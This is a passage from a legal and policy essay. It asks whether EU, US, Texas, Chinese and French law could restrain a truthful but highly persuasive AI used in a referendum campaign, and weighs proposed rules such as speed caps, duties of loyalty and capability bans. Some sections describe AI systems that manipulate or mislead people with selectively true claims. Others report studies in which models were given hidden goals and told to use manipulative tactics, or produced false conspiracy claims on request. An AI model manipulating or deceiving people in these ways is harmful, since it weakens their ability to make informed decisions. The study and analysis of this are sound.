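In its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission explains how it interprets each element of the ban. Paragraph numbers below refer to the version of 4 February 2025. The Guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In paragraph 57, the Commission says that authorities should read the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and lead to the highest fines. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

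| Element | Paragraphs | Test case | Variant (a), true claims chosen to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned technique | 63–75 | Doubtful, unless overload counts | Yes, deception |
| Material distortion | 76–84 | Only if voters end up less able to decide | Probably |
| A different decision | 77–84 | Yes, for some voters | Yes, for some voters |
| Significant harm | 85–96 | Probably not | Probably not |

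### The technique

The Act does not define any of the three kinds of technique. The Commission's typical examples of subliminal techniques are images flashed too quickly to notice and sounds hidden beneath other sounds, whereas the AI in the test case uses text that voters consciously read. But paragraph 65 also describes people who are unaware of how an influence works or what it does to their decisions. Few voters know that longer lists of claims tend to persuade more. If their ignorance made such a list subliminal, most advertising would be too, because few shoppers know why a jingle works. A court would probably limit the term to influences that people don't notice at all.

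Overloading voters with claims fits better as a purposefully manipulative technique. Under paragraph 67, this is a technique designed or objectively aimed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, usually by exploiting biases or other weaknesses. If voters take the length of a list as a sign that the case is strong, an AI that piles up claims may be exploiting that bias. Nobody has to have planned this, because paragraph 69 covers systems that learn manipulative methods from their training data or because training rewarded them. An AI trained to win votes could have learned to overload voters even if the campaign that trained it never chose that tactic. However, if the claims persuade because people understand and accept them, the AI is not using a manipulative technique.

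The notice that opens each conversation helps the campaign, but the ban could still apply. Paragraph 68 extends the ban to people who know that someone is trying to influence them but cannot control or resist it. The open conversations that Velez and colleagues tested changed people's opinions even though they recognised the attempt. That is weak evidence that they couldn't resist, because most of them did not change sides on the ballot question.

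The Guidelines come closest to treating persuasive power itself as suspicious when they give the example of an AI that uses personal data to tailor "highly persuasive messages". But the example also requires that the messages influence people to the point of significant harm. It also focuses on tailoring, which contributed only a little to AI's advantage in the 2025 experiments.

The AI in the test case doesn't deceive anyone, but deception is easier to prove in variant (a). Paragraph 70 covers misleading as well as false information, and paragraph 80 adopts the EU consumer law principle that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision. An AI that truthfully tells voters that 60% of households will pay less tax, and lets them conclude that nobody will pay more, is using a deceptive technique. Disclosing that the speaker is an AI would not necessarily protect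 the campaign.

An AI that occasionally invents facts by accident is an intermediate case. The Commission would usually excuse a developer who warned users and built in safeguards, but it is less forgiving if someone uses the system in a setting the Commission lists as sensitive, such as elections.

### Lawful persuasion

Paragraphs 127 to 133 place "lawful persuasion" outside the ban. This is the Commission's term for influence that stays within the limits of Article 5. The phrase does not appear in the Article itself, so it is not a separate defence. A lawful persuader is open about the system's aims and how it works, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate that information and choose freely. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason.

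The campaign meets most of this description. It names itself, tells the truth and talks only to people who agree to talk. It is less clear whether the campaign explains how the AI works, because the notice does not mention that the AI is far more persuasive than a human canvasser. An AI that makes forty claims in ten minutes also may not help people evaluate them.

Paragraph 129 adds that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This test may work for a shop assistant, but it doesn't suit politics, because the two sides of a referendum disagree about what is in voters' interests. Each side would conclude that the other's ordinary canvassers fail the test.

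The Commission also counts compliance with other laws in a persuader's favour. In paragraph 142, it says that following the EU's rules on political advertising will help to keep the profiling and targeting of voters within lawful persuasion. A campaign that obeys those rules and tells the truth therefore has a strong case that its persuasion is lawful, even before anyone considers harm.

### Facts delivered too fast to weigh

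The 2026 experiments would help an authority prove that an AI changed some voters' decisions, because they compared people who talked to an AI with a control group. Paragraph 84 allows an authority to rely on scientific evidence of what a system is likely to do, without waiting for the effect to occur. It would be harder to prove that the AI impaired those voters' ability to make an informed decision, because every successful argument leads someone to decide differently.

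Paragraph 78 describes an appreciable impairment as a substantially reduced ability to make informed and autonomous decisions. According to paragraph 79, an informed decision requires understanding the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI might affect one's behaviour. These paragraphs do not limit impairment to false or missing information, so in principle, true facts that arrive faster than people can weigh them could impair a decision.

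An authority could test this by dividing voters at random into three groups. One would have no conversation, another would talk to the AI at its normal speed, and the last would receive the same claims spread over a week. Just before the vote, researchers would ask everyone what each option would do and what the best arguments on each side were. If the people who talked to the AI at normal speed understood less than those who had no conversation, the AI would have reduced their ability to decide. If they understood more, it would have informed them, even if they learned less than the group that received the claims over a week. Asking voters whether they felt informed wouldn't be enough, because listeners in the experiments felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

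The campaign could reasonably reply that the conversation is in writing, so a voter can stop, scroll back and check a claim. It could add that she makes her decision at the polling station, perhaps weeks later, and may have thought about the arguments or heard the other side by then. Both replies are weaker if the conversation takes place the night before the vote.

The AI's one-sidedness is probably a weak objection, even though paragraph 79 refers to the risks and benefits of each choice. An advocate who leaves out the other side's case does not usually make voters forget what they already know. An authority would have a better argument if the voter did not realise how persuasive the AI was, because she would then misjudge its effect on her own behaviour. The campaign could largely answer that argument by adding a plain warning to its notice.

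In variant (a), the impairment is much easier to show. A voter who wrongly believes that nobody's taxes will rise lacks basic information about one of the options. Researchers could ask voters whether anyone's taxes will rise, and then find out how many would have voted differently if they had known the answer.

### Is a changed vote a significant harm?

Paragraph 86 lists four main types of harm: physical, psychological, financial and economic. It adds that broader harms to society may compound these. The Commission's examples include suicide, addiction-like behaviour and serious financial losses. The examples closest to politics involve extremism, polarisation and violence, rather than a change in how somebody votes.

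The harm to the voter is hard to identify. She is not ill or poorer, and she may be pleased with her vote. Suppose the referendum approves a tax that costs her household €400 a year. Her own vote almost certainly didn't decide the result, so an authority would have to add up all the votes that the AI changed. Whether those votes caused the tax would depend on how close the result was, which nobody knows beforehand. The tax may also pay for hospitals that she uses. The authority would have to decide that the country had voted the wrong way before it could call the result a harm.

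The people who lost the referendum could make a similar complaint as a group, since the Act covers harm to "another person or group of persons". But they would run into the same problem, because if their defeat counted as a harm, every effective campaign would harm the voters on the other side.

A neutral version of the complaint is that the AI damaged democracy by depriving many people of an informed choice, whichever way they voted. The Commission gives this some support in paragraph 93, where it tells authorities to consider indirect and systemic effects. In paragraph 92, it treats the number of people affected and the difficulty of reversing a harm as signs that the harm is significant, and a referendum result affects everyone and is hard to undo.

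But paragraph 91 says that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. A slight loss to each of half a million voters would not obviously meet that condition, even if the total loss were serious. Treating impairment of people's ability to decide as the significant harm would also make the fourth element redundant, because the second element already requires that impairment. Paragraph 134 confirms that manipulation without likely significant harm falls outside the ban.

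The campaign in variant (a) therefore probably escapes the ban too. It uses a technique the ban covers and probably distorts voters' decisions, but the authority would still struggle to identify a harm without taking sides.

Selling a credit card the same way is much riskier. If the AI in variant (c) also uses true statements to mislead customers about the interest rate, and thousands of them run up debts they can't repay, all four elements are plausibly present. The Act covers voters as well as customers, but its harm requirement makes it much easier to use on behalf of customers.

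### Age, disability and poverty

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the authority does not have to prove that the AI appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision because, according to paragraph 113, these vulnerabilities already reduce that ability.

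The categories in Article 5(1)(b) do not cover everything that makes people easy to persuade. Under paragraph 109, temporary unemployment and over-indebtedness can count, but not loneliness or grievances, since anyone may experience those. A user's bereavement and loneliness are therefore not vulnerabilities under Article 5(1)(b), although an AI companion that learns of her grief and exploits it could still violate Article 5(1)(a).

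The campaign in the test case offers the same conversation to five million adults, many of whom are old, disabled or poor. It does not violate Article 5(1)(b) just because some of them are easier to persuade. It would come closer to the ban if its AI learned that older voters gave in when overwhelmed and began overwhelming them deliberately. So would the ministry in variant (d) if its AI used claimants' dependence on unemployment benefit to win their votes. Even then, an authority would have to show significant harm.

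### Intent, falsity and a narrow ban

In *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue that the words "deploys" and "purposefully" in the ban treat a statistical system as if it had intentions. They worry that investigators will try to discover what the AI intended. They would prefer investigators to ask what pattern of output the system produced and which people set it up that way.

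Li and colleagues also think that "purposefully" requires proof of a manipulative purpose, and that the ban therefore misses manipulation that emerges from training. They further object that the Act treats accuracy as a sign that a system is not manipulating anyone. An AI can flatter users, frame opinions selectively or make a slanted recommendation without saying anything false.

The Commission's Guidelines address much of this criticism by saying that the ban can cover techniques an AI learned without anyone intending it to, unintended effects, and accurate information that misleads. The criticism still has some force because the Guidelines are not binding. A court could interpret "purposefully" more strictly, particularly if it followed the advice to read the ban narrowly.

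The requirement of significant harm, which Li and colleagues also criticise, is a bigger obstacle. If an authority investigated the effects of the AI in the test case as Lasser-Chere and colleagues recommend, it would find that the AI had changed many votes, but it would still have to explain why that was harmful.

There are still good reasons to keep the ban narrow. Manipulation is hard to define, and a campaign that can't tell whether its arguments are legal may stay silent to avoid a large fine. If a changed vote counted as significant harm, an authority could use the ban against whichever side it thought had misled the public. Less serious manipulation can still be illegal under consumer, data protection or advertising law.

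*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 without widening the ban on manipulative techniques. It left Article 5(1)(a) and (b) unchanged but added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026. According to the preamble, they are justified limits on freedom of expression because they are "closely tailored". It would be very difficult to describe a forbidden argument about taxes as precisely as a ban on sexual images can describe the forbidden output, down to the parts of the body shown.

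The AI Act's main rule on manipulation is a narrow ban that may not apply to a campaign that deceives half a million voters, even though protecting democracy is one of the Act's stated aims.

### Who would enforce it

National market surveillance authorities, which also deal with unsafe products, enforce the ban, and anyone may complain to them. Complaints are an unreliable guide to this kind of persuasion. A voter persuaded by a campaign's AI usually thinks the AI was right and so is unlikely to complain, while the campaign's opponents have a reason to complain even if the campaign did nothing wrong.

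The 2026 regulation gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, it now has sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built by the same company, or group of companies, as the underlying model. A campaign that rents somebody else's model remains under national supervision, while the developer in variant (e) would normally answer to the AI Office. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, it has up to four months to say whether it will, while the campaign in the test case lasts only weeks.

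Supervision also took longer to organise than planned. The European Parliament and Council gave the delay in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing other parts of the Act. The AI Office must publish any decision that a company broke the rules, including any fine, so a decision about political persuasion would give campaigns some guidance. It may be impossible to fine the ministry in variant (d), because each country decides how far its public bodies can be fined under the Act.

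### Systems intended to influence votes

Another rule in the Act fits the campaign much better, but it regulates AI systems instead of banning them. Point 8(b) of Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. The AI in the test case clearly qualifies, and the rule does not require deception, impairment or harm.

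The exception covers systems whose output voters do not encounter directly, such as campaign logistics software that decides which streets to canvass. A tool that tells canvassers what to say is harder to classify, because voters hear the AI's arguments from a person. A campaign might use such a tool to avoid the rules, although its canvassers would lack the speed that gave AI most of its advantage in the experiments.

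The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, keep records, meet an appropriate standard of accuracy and allow human oversight. A campaign that turns a general-purpose model into a system for winning votes may count as its provider. None of these duties limits persuasion, but risk management must cover fundamental rights, so an authority could ask whether the campaign had checked that voters could follow what its AI was saying. The campaign might then have to slow the conversations down, even if everything the AI said was true and lawful.

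These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them until 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by that date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A campaign AI may soon lose that exemption, since campaigns will want the newest models. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, so the ministry in variant (d) could have several more years than a private campaign if its system was already in use. Yet the ministry poses the greater risk, because a government can reach voters more easily and has more power over them.

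The general assistant in variant (e) may avoid the classification altogether, because point 8(b) depends on what a system is for.

### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. According to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, this obligation has applied since 2 August 2026, unaffected by the delay to the high-risk rules. Developers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Developers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to do so.

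The AI in the test case complies with Article 50's disclosure rule in its first message. So does the AI in variant (b), because the rule requires it to disclose that it is a machine but not who is paying for it. Voters depend on the EU's political advertising rules to learn the sponsor's name.

The Act also requires a label on some AI-written text about matters of public interest, but only if someone publishes it to inform the public. Half a million private conversations would probably not count as publishing, even though together they reach more people than many newspapers do.

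The Commission sensibly treats disclosure mainly as a protection against deception. Disclosure is unlikely to make AI much less persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that an AI was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. Li and colleagues think brief disclaimers protect companies from blame more than they help users judge what they read.

### Testing models for harmful manipulation

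The Act also applies to the general-purpose models on which a campaign would build its AI. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how. Those risks include harmful manipulation, and the code covers the use of persuasion to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations. In that respect, it fits the test case more closely than Article 5 does.

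*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how one developer, Google DeepMind, tests for this risk. The researchers ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a question of public policy, finance or health. Some then discussed it with the AI for at least five exchanges, and the rest read information cards. Both the conversation and the cards favoured one side. Afterwards participants gave their view again and chose whether to act on it, including by committing money.

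The researchers gave the AI a hidden goal in every conversation. In one version of the experiment, they told it to pursue the goal with specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they did not ask for manipulation and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. This let them measure how often the model used manipulative tactics in each version and, separately, how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

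In the study, the model could manipulate when told to, and it could change what people believed and did. Results differed between subjects and countries, so a developer can't assume that a model that seems safe on health questions in America will be as safe in a European referendum. Using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make the model more successful.

That last result means a regulator could not reliably identify the most influential model by counting manipulative tactics. Measuring how much opinions change would identify it, but could not show whether the model had manipulated people or given them good reasons, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". The AI in the test case might use hardly any manipulative tactics and still change more minds than any model that relied on them.

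They define manipulation by its method, as influence that circumvents or weakens people's capacity to reason, and regard it as harmful even when it fails. By that definition, the AI in the test case manipulates voters only if it overloads them. They read the code as focusing mainly on harmful outcomes, which could include the effect of a truthful campaign on an election. They also count small harms to individuals as a possible sign of large harm to society, while the Commission wants the effect on each person to be significant. A developer could therefore report a serious risk of manipulation from a model whose use in a campaign would not violate Article 5.

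If a developer found such a risk, it could limit the model's persuasive abilities or refuse to serve political campaigns. But the duty to look for systemic risks depends partly on how much computing power went into a model. Li and colleagues object that smaller models can be just as misleading. A campaign could choose a model below the threshold, whose developer would have no duty to run these tests.

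### Platforms and their risks

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, regulates the companies through which a campaign would reach voters. The largest platforms and search engines have to assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. According to paragraph 140 of the Commission's Guidelines, these assessments must consider deliberate manipulation and automated exploitation of a service.

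These duties apply even when nobody says anything false. A platform could decide that a highly persuasive campaign AI endangers a fair vote, and limit how many people the AI may contact or show voters an invitation from the other side. Such measures could affect the campaign more than a fine, because its main difficulty is reaching voters. But they would also let a private company decide how much truthful political persuasion its users should receive, and they would not affect conversations on the campaign's own website.

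The act has a more specific rule against "dark patterns", designs that mislead or pressure people into choices they do not really want. For example, it bars a platform from making the button for ending a conversation almost impossible to find. Li and colleagues point out that this rule covers the design of the interface but not what an AI writes. They fear that regulators will have little basis for acting against accurate answers that steer people.

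The risk assessments may partly fill that gap in variant (e). If a developer's assistant is part of a very large platform or search engine, the 2026 regulation makes the platform's own assessment the starting point for supervising the assistant. The company would have to consider whether the assistant's slant could affect the referendum. It would also be the first to judge how serious that risk was, though an auditor and the European Commission could challenge its answer. Tsirtsis and colleagues were unsure whether a judge would treat a slight slant as a systemic risk. A deliberate attempt to win a referendum would be a stronger case, if investigators could discover it before the vote.

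## Rules that would target persuasive power itself

Existing law mostly leaves the campaign in the test case free to talk to voters, so a legislature would need a new rule to restrain it. Scholars, legislators and AI developers have produced several possible rules. Many apply only when there is some wrong other than persuasion, so they would not cover the campaign, and those that would stop it tend to stop many other people as well.

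### A right not to be manipulated

In a 2021 essay, Sunstein argued that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, by officials as well as by companies. He was more cautious about a legal right, because a vague law would prohibit too much. He suggested that legislatures begin with specific practices that amount to theft, such as taking people's money without their real consent. One example is a free trial that quietly becomes a paid subscription.

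That narrow right does not cover the test case, because the campaign takes nothing from anyone. A broad right might cover it, if forty claims in ten minutes overload voters and overload counts as manipulation. But a broad right would also let people sue over tearful charity appeals, frightening sermons and guilt trips. American judges would probably find such a law too vague to apply to political speech before they reached strict scrutiny.

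European judges have slightly more law to draw on. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to "hold opinions without interference" and allows no exceptions. But the UN committee that interprets the treaty says this forbids any effort to coerce people's opinions, and a voter who can end the conversation has not been coerced.

A provision of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, in force since January 2026, is titled "Manipulation of Human Behavior", but it does not use manipulation as the test for a violation. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" physical self-harm, harm to another person, or crime. It does not mention falsehood or secrecy, so a developer or deployer could violate it with a system that openly tells the truth. The ban depends on the act the AI encourages, and voting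 is not one of the listed acts.

The bill as first introduced in the Texas Legislature had a second clause that barred AI systems only from intentionally using deceptive trade practices, though its heading, "Manipulation of human behavior to circumvent informed decision-making", might have fitted the overload argument. The enacted chapter omits the clause.

Even the surviving clause may cover too much. An AI that encouraged people to join a peaceful sit-in on a public road would be encouraging a crime, but *Brandenburg* protects such advocacy unless it is likely to produce lawbreaking at once. The Texas chapter forbids reading it to impose a requirement that adversely affects free speech, so a court would probably narrow the clause to fit *Brandenburg*. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out that the act applies to ordinary organisations that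 use AI as well as to the companies that build it. A campaign would have little to fear in practice, because the attorney general must give an offender 60 days to fix the violation before suing, and the campaign in the test case would be over by then.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, come closer to banning manipulation itself. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not play on users' emotions, or use similar methods, to lead them into "unreasonable decisions" that damage their lawful interests. Providers also may not encourage emotional dependency or keep users talking after they ask to leave. The latter ban would outlaw the "one more thing" reply that companion apps have used so effectively.

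An English report by the World Internet Conference (2026) uses "irrational" where the law firm uses "unreasonable". Which word is right matters a great deal, because "unreasonable" could cover a decision that somebody made carefully but an official thinks is wrong, while "irrational" covers only decisions made badly.

China's rules would probably not cover the test case, a single conversation about a tax. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the draft published at the end of 2025 might cover either only AI companions or nearly every chatbot. The final version applies to services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, and it expressly excludes customer service, work assistants and systems that answer factual questions. It might cover an AI that befriended voters for months before raising the tax.

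### An AI that has to be loyal

In 2021, the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed that companies should owe a duty of loyalty to the people who trust them with their data. The duty would bar companies from designing services that work against those people's best interests. Applied to AI, it would bar them from designing an assistant that puts the aims of its developer or an advertiser ahead of its user's.

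This rule suits variant (e) well. People consult an assistant for their own purposes, so a developer that uses the answers to win a referendum betrays their trust, even if every answer is true. The duty would also cover the shopping chatbot that warned people about every book except the sponsored ones.

The campaign's AI is different because it never claims to be on the voter's side. To cover it, a legislature would have to require every AI to be loyal to whomever it is talking to, and then no one could use an AI as an advocate. A tenants' union, for example, could not use one to negotiate with a landlord, because the AI would have to be loyal to the landlord too.

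Loyalty is also hard to define in politics. If it means advancing the user's interests, someone has to decide whether a higher tax is in her interest. A more workable rule would require the assistant to follow the user's instructions and to tell her if it is pursuing anyone else's aims. An official could enforce that rule without judging whether the tax would benefit her.

States already require lawyers and doctors to be loyal to their clients and patients, but in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with weaker protection. A rule against secretly serving a sponsor would resemble existing law on deception and might well survive, but a rule that prevented a developer from openly stating its view of a referendum would conflict with *Moody*. European courts would probably be more receptive to such rules, since consumer law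 there already requires traders to show professional diligence.

Even if the law did not restrict the campaign in the test case, a voter's own loyal assistant could read all forty claims, drop the trivial ones and look for what the campaign left out. This remedy adds speech without restricting any, but it works only for people who have such an assistant, and only if the assistant's developer has no stake in the vote.

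### Truth across the whole argument

A duty of truthfulness could apply to an argument as a whole, forbidding an AI from leaving people with a false overall impression. The Federal Trade Commission already applies this test to advertisements.

Variant (a) would breach the duty, though most current law permits it in politics. The test case would not, because its AI does not select or arrange its claims to mislead. This is arguably the right result if the objection to AI persuasion is that people end up misinformed.

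It is hard to decide which impressions are false. Each campaign could nominate five factual questions that published statistics can answer, such as what share of households would pay more tax. Researchers would put the ten questions to voters who had talked to the AI and to a random group who had not. If the first group did worse, the AI would have broken the rule. No official would have to say what voters "needed to hear", but somebody would still have to review the questions, and a campaign could mislead people about a subject the questions didn't cover.

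A stricter version would require every AI to present both sides. The fairness doctrine put a similar duty on American broadcasters, who had to cover controversial issues and air opposing views. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969 because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. The Federal Communications Commission abandoned it in 1987, partly because it thought stations were avoiding controversy to escape the duty. The scarcity argument is weaker for AI because anyone can start another chatbot, unless a court accepted that only a few companies can build the best models. Courts that protect deliberate lies about ballot measures would be unlikely to accept even the milder version.

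France has gone further than the United States could. In the months before a national election, a 2018 law lets a judge act within 48 hours against inaccurate or misleading factual claims spread online deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. The law seems to fit variant (a) closely, but it probably wouldn't cover a subtle half-truth about taxes. The Constitutional Council approved it only on the understanding that it applies to claims that are objectively and obviously false or misleading, and not to opinions or simple exaggeration. The law also concerns services that communicate with the public, which may exclude private conversations.

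### Shorter, slower messages

Suppose that, for the eight weeks before a vote, a law limited automated campaign messages to 60 words and made the system wait 90 seconds before each reply. Unlike the earlier rules, this one would restrain the AI in the test case even if no one found that it had misled or manipulated a voter.

A cap on pace would reduce an AI's persuasive power but not eliminate it. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to about the pace of a debater, its effect fell by 4.2 points from roughly 14. If a campaign's gains fell by the same proportion, one that would have kept 42,000 extra supporters after a month would keep about 29,000. This estimate is rough because some voters would tire of waiting and leave, but the campaign could also invite more people, since computing costs so little. The cap would not limit how many conversations the AI could hold at once.

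The cap would also frustrate people who want a detailed answer. Someone who asks the AI to explain a forty-page tax proposal would wait a minute and a half for 60 words. An exception for voters who ask for more would solve much of this problem, and the AI would keep its advantage only with people who chose to read on.

Whether American courts would call the cap neutral depends on which messages it covers. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town had set different size limits for political signs, ideological signs and signs giving directions to events. The Supreme Court held that the code was based on content because it treated subjects differently, even though it favoured no side and the town may have had innocent reasons. A cap on referendum messages would also single out a subject, so strict scrutiny would apply. A cap on every automated message would avoid that objection but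 would severely disrupt tutoring, translation and customer service to regulate a few weeks of campaigning.

The best precedent for a state defending such a rule is *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban in Trenton, New Jersey, on trucks that broadcast "loud and raucous" sound in the streets. A sound truck, like an AI, lets one advocate do what would otherwise take many, and the city could restrict the trucks regardless of what they broadcast. The comparison fails in two ways. First, the leading opinion stressed that people could not escape the noise as they could refuse a pamphlet, and a voter can refuse an AI just as easily. Second, a longer message may contain reasons that a shorter one has no room for, whereas extra volume adds nothing to an argument. Justice Hugo Black also objected in dissent that such bans favour people who can afford newspapers and broadcasting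 over those who cannot, and a limit on cheap AI would be open to the same objection.

European courts would ask whether the limit was proportionate. In *Bowman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a British law that let outsiders spend no more than £5 on supporting or opposing a particular candidate before an election. The spending limit had effectively prevented an anti-abortion campaigner from distributing leaflets. The court upheld the restriction in *Animal Defenders*, largely because the charity had other good ways to reach the public. A speed cap would still let a campaign use leaflets, speeches and even AI, so the cap would have a fair chance of being upheld if a government could show that voters were overwhelmed.

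### Limits on personal data

Many proposals would stop campaigns from using personal data to tailor their arguments. The EU's advertising rules already restrict this, and a stricter law could forbid a campaign's AI from adapting to anything it knows about a voter. In the 2025 experiments, however, tailoring added less than half a point to the persuasive effect, so the AI in the test case could comply and remain almost as persuasive.

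A complete ban on personalization would make conversations worse. The AI would have to tell a pensioner about student loans, and disregard a tenant's statement that she cared only about rent. It would make more sense to restrict the use of data that show when a person is easiest to sway, such as signs of sleeplessness or grief. Nobody has yet measured how much more persuasive such data could make an AI, but using them is close to what courts object to in cases of undue influence.

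In the United States, a ban on using personal data that applied only to persuasion would look much like Vermont's law in *Sorrell*. A general privacy law that required consent for each use of personal data, whatever the purpose, would be much safer from a First Amendment challenge. European law already works largely that way. There are good reasons for such laws, but they are unlikely to weaken a truthful persuader.

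### The same AI for both campaigns

A legislature could instead require any developer that serves one campaign to serve its rivals on the same terms. Similarly, under American broadcasting law, a station that gives or sells airtime to one candidate must generally offer equal opportunities to the others. The broadcasting rule does not cover ballot measures.

Equal access addresses the worry that whoever controls the best AI will always win. It silences no one and does not require anyone to measure persuasion. But it helps voters only if they hear from both campaigns, and most may hear from only one. It could also force a developer to work for a party it finds abhorrent, unless the developer refused all political customers. Offering both sides the same terms also may not give them the same results. A model trained to be accurate produces weaker arguments for a side with few supporting facts,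 and that side might complain that it had received an inferior product.

Whether an American court would uphold the rule would depend on whether a developer is speaking when its model writes. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress require law schools to admit military recruiters if their universities wanted federal money, because hosting recruiters was not speech by the schools. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples against her beliefs. If Salib is right that developers do not speak through their models, renting out a model is more like hosting a recruiter. On Barthold's view, it is more like designing a website, and a developer could refuse a campaign whose message it disliked.

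### A ceiling on persuasive ability

The most direct rule would bar any AI that persuades people more than a set amount. Such a limit would conflict with the persuasion principle, and it would also be hard to apply because a model's persuasiveness depends on the topic. An AI can hardly raise support for a policy that almost everyone already likes, but it can move people a long way on a subject they have never considered. The same model might therefore be legal in a referendum on abortion and illegal in one on water rates, so a regulator could not certify it on the basis of a single test.

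A developer also could not easily build a model that was bad only at persuasion, because AI persuades largely by recalling relevant facts and setting them out quickly, which is also how it teaches and advises.

Some American legislators do want to ban AI systems for what they can do. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their plan, includes in that term any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A superhuman persuader might contribute to that, but winning a referendum with true arguments does not overthrow a government.

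The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes two of them, the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more, the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. None of these traits is persuasion, though the ability to deceive humans comes closest.

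That trait could make the campaign's AI illegal even though it never deceives anyone, because the bill bans systems based on what they can do. Three of the four advanced models in the experiments by Costello and colleagues usually promoted conspiracy theories on request, often with false claims. A campaign that used one of those models honestly would still be using a banned system, as would a school that used one to teach chemistry. Reason objects that, by the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies have already built, and that its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Prison terms could reach 20 years, according to Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

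*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would separately pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of AI had set rules. The bill defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. A pause might delay more persuasive systems, but existing ones would still be more persuasive than expert humans.

Courts might judge a ban on dangerous capabilities more leniently than a ban on persuasive speech, because its purpose is unrelated to any message. The bill's breadth would still be a problem, since it would take a general writing and research tool away from everyone who uses it to speak. The question may not arise soon, because Cappelletti thinks the bill is very unlikely to pass in the current Congress. Supporters of a similar ban in Britain have cited AI's potential influence on people as one reason for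 it. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a speech warning that superintelligent AI could run "sophisticated influence operations".

Developers set their own capability limits in voluntary safety frameworks, which list the abilities that call for stronger safeguards. They have disagreed about persuasion. Under its first framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI graded models on persuasion alongside hacking and weapons design. The top risk grade was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its rules on how models behave, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

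Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction five months later by adding a threshold for "harmful manipulation". The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 policy that persuasion was not yet understood well enough for the company to make commitments.

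Of these policies, OpenAI's ban on campaigning would most clearly stop the test case, and it is simpler than anything a legislature has written. The First Amendment prevents Congress from imposing such a ban, but a company may refuse political customers for any reason. A company's policy may not last, however. In August 2025 Anthropic replaced its broad ban on campaign material with a narrower one on uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. A campaign that disliked every company's terms could also download a model with public weights and run it on its own computers.

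### An AI that gets children vaccinated

Suppose a health department uses the same method as the campaign during a measles outbreak, inviting the parents of unvaccinated children to talk to an AI. The AI names the department, makes only true claims and does not arrange them to mislead. Of the 10,000 parents who take part, 2,000 vaccinate a child who would otherwise have gone unvaccinated. Most people would call this a success, because measles can kill and the vaccine is safe for nearly all children.

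| Rule | Referendum AI | Vaccination AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right not to be manipulated | Lawful unless it overloads voters | Lawful unless it overloads parents |
| Loyalty to the listener | Not covered, unless every AI owes loyalty | Must put each child first |
| Truth across the argument | Lawful | Lawful if it is fair about side effects |
| Speed cap | Keeps about 70% of its effect | Up to 600 fewer vaccinations, if the cap covers health |
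| No tailoring | Barely affected | Cannot respond to a child's medical history |
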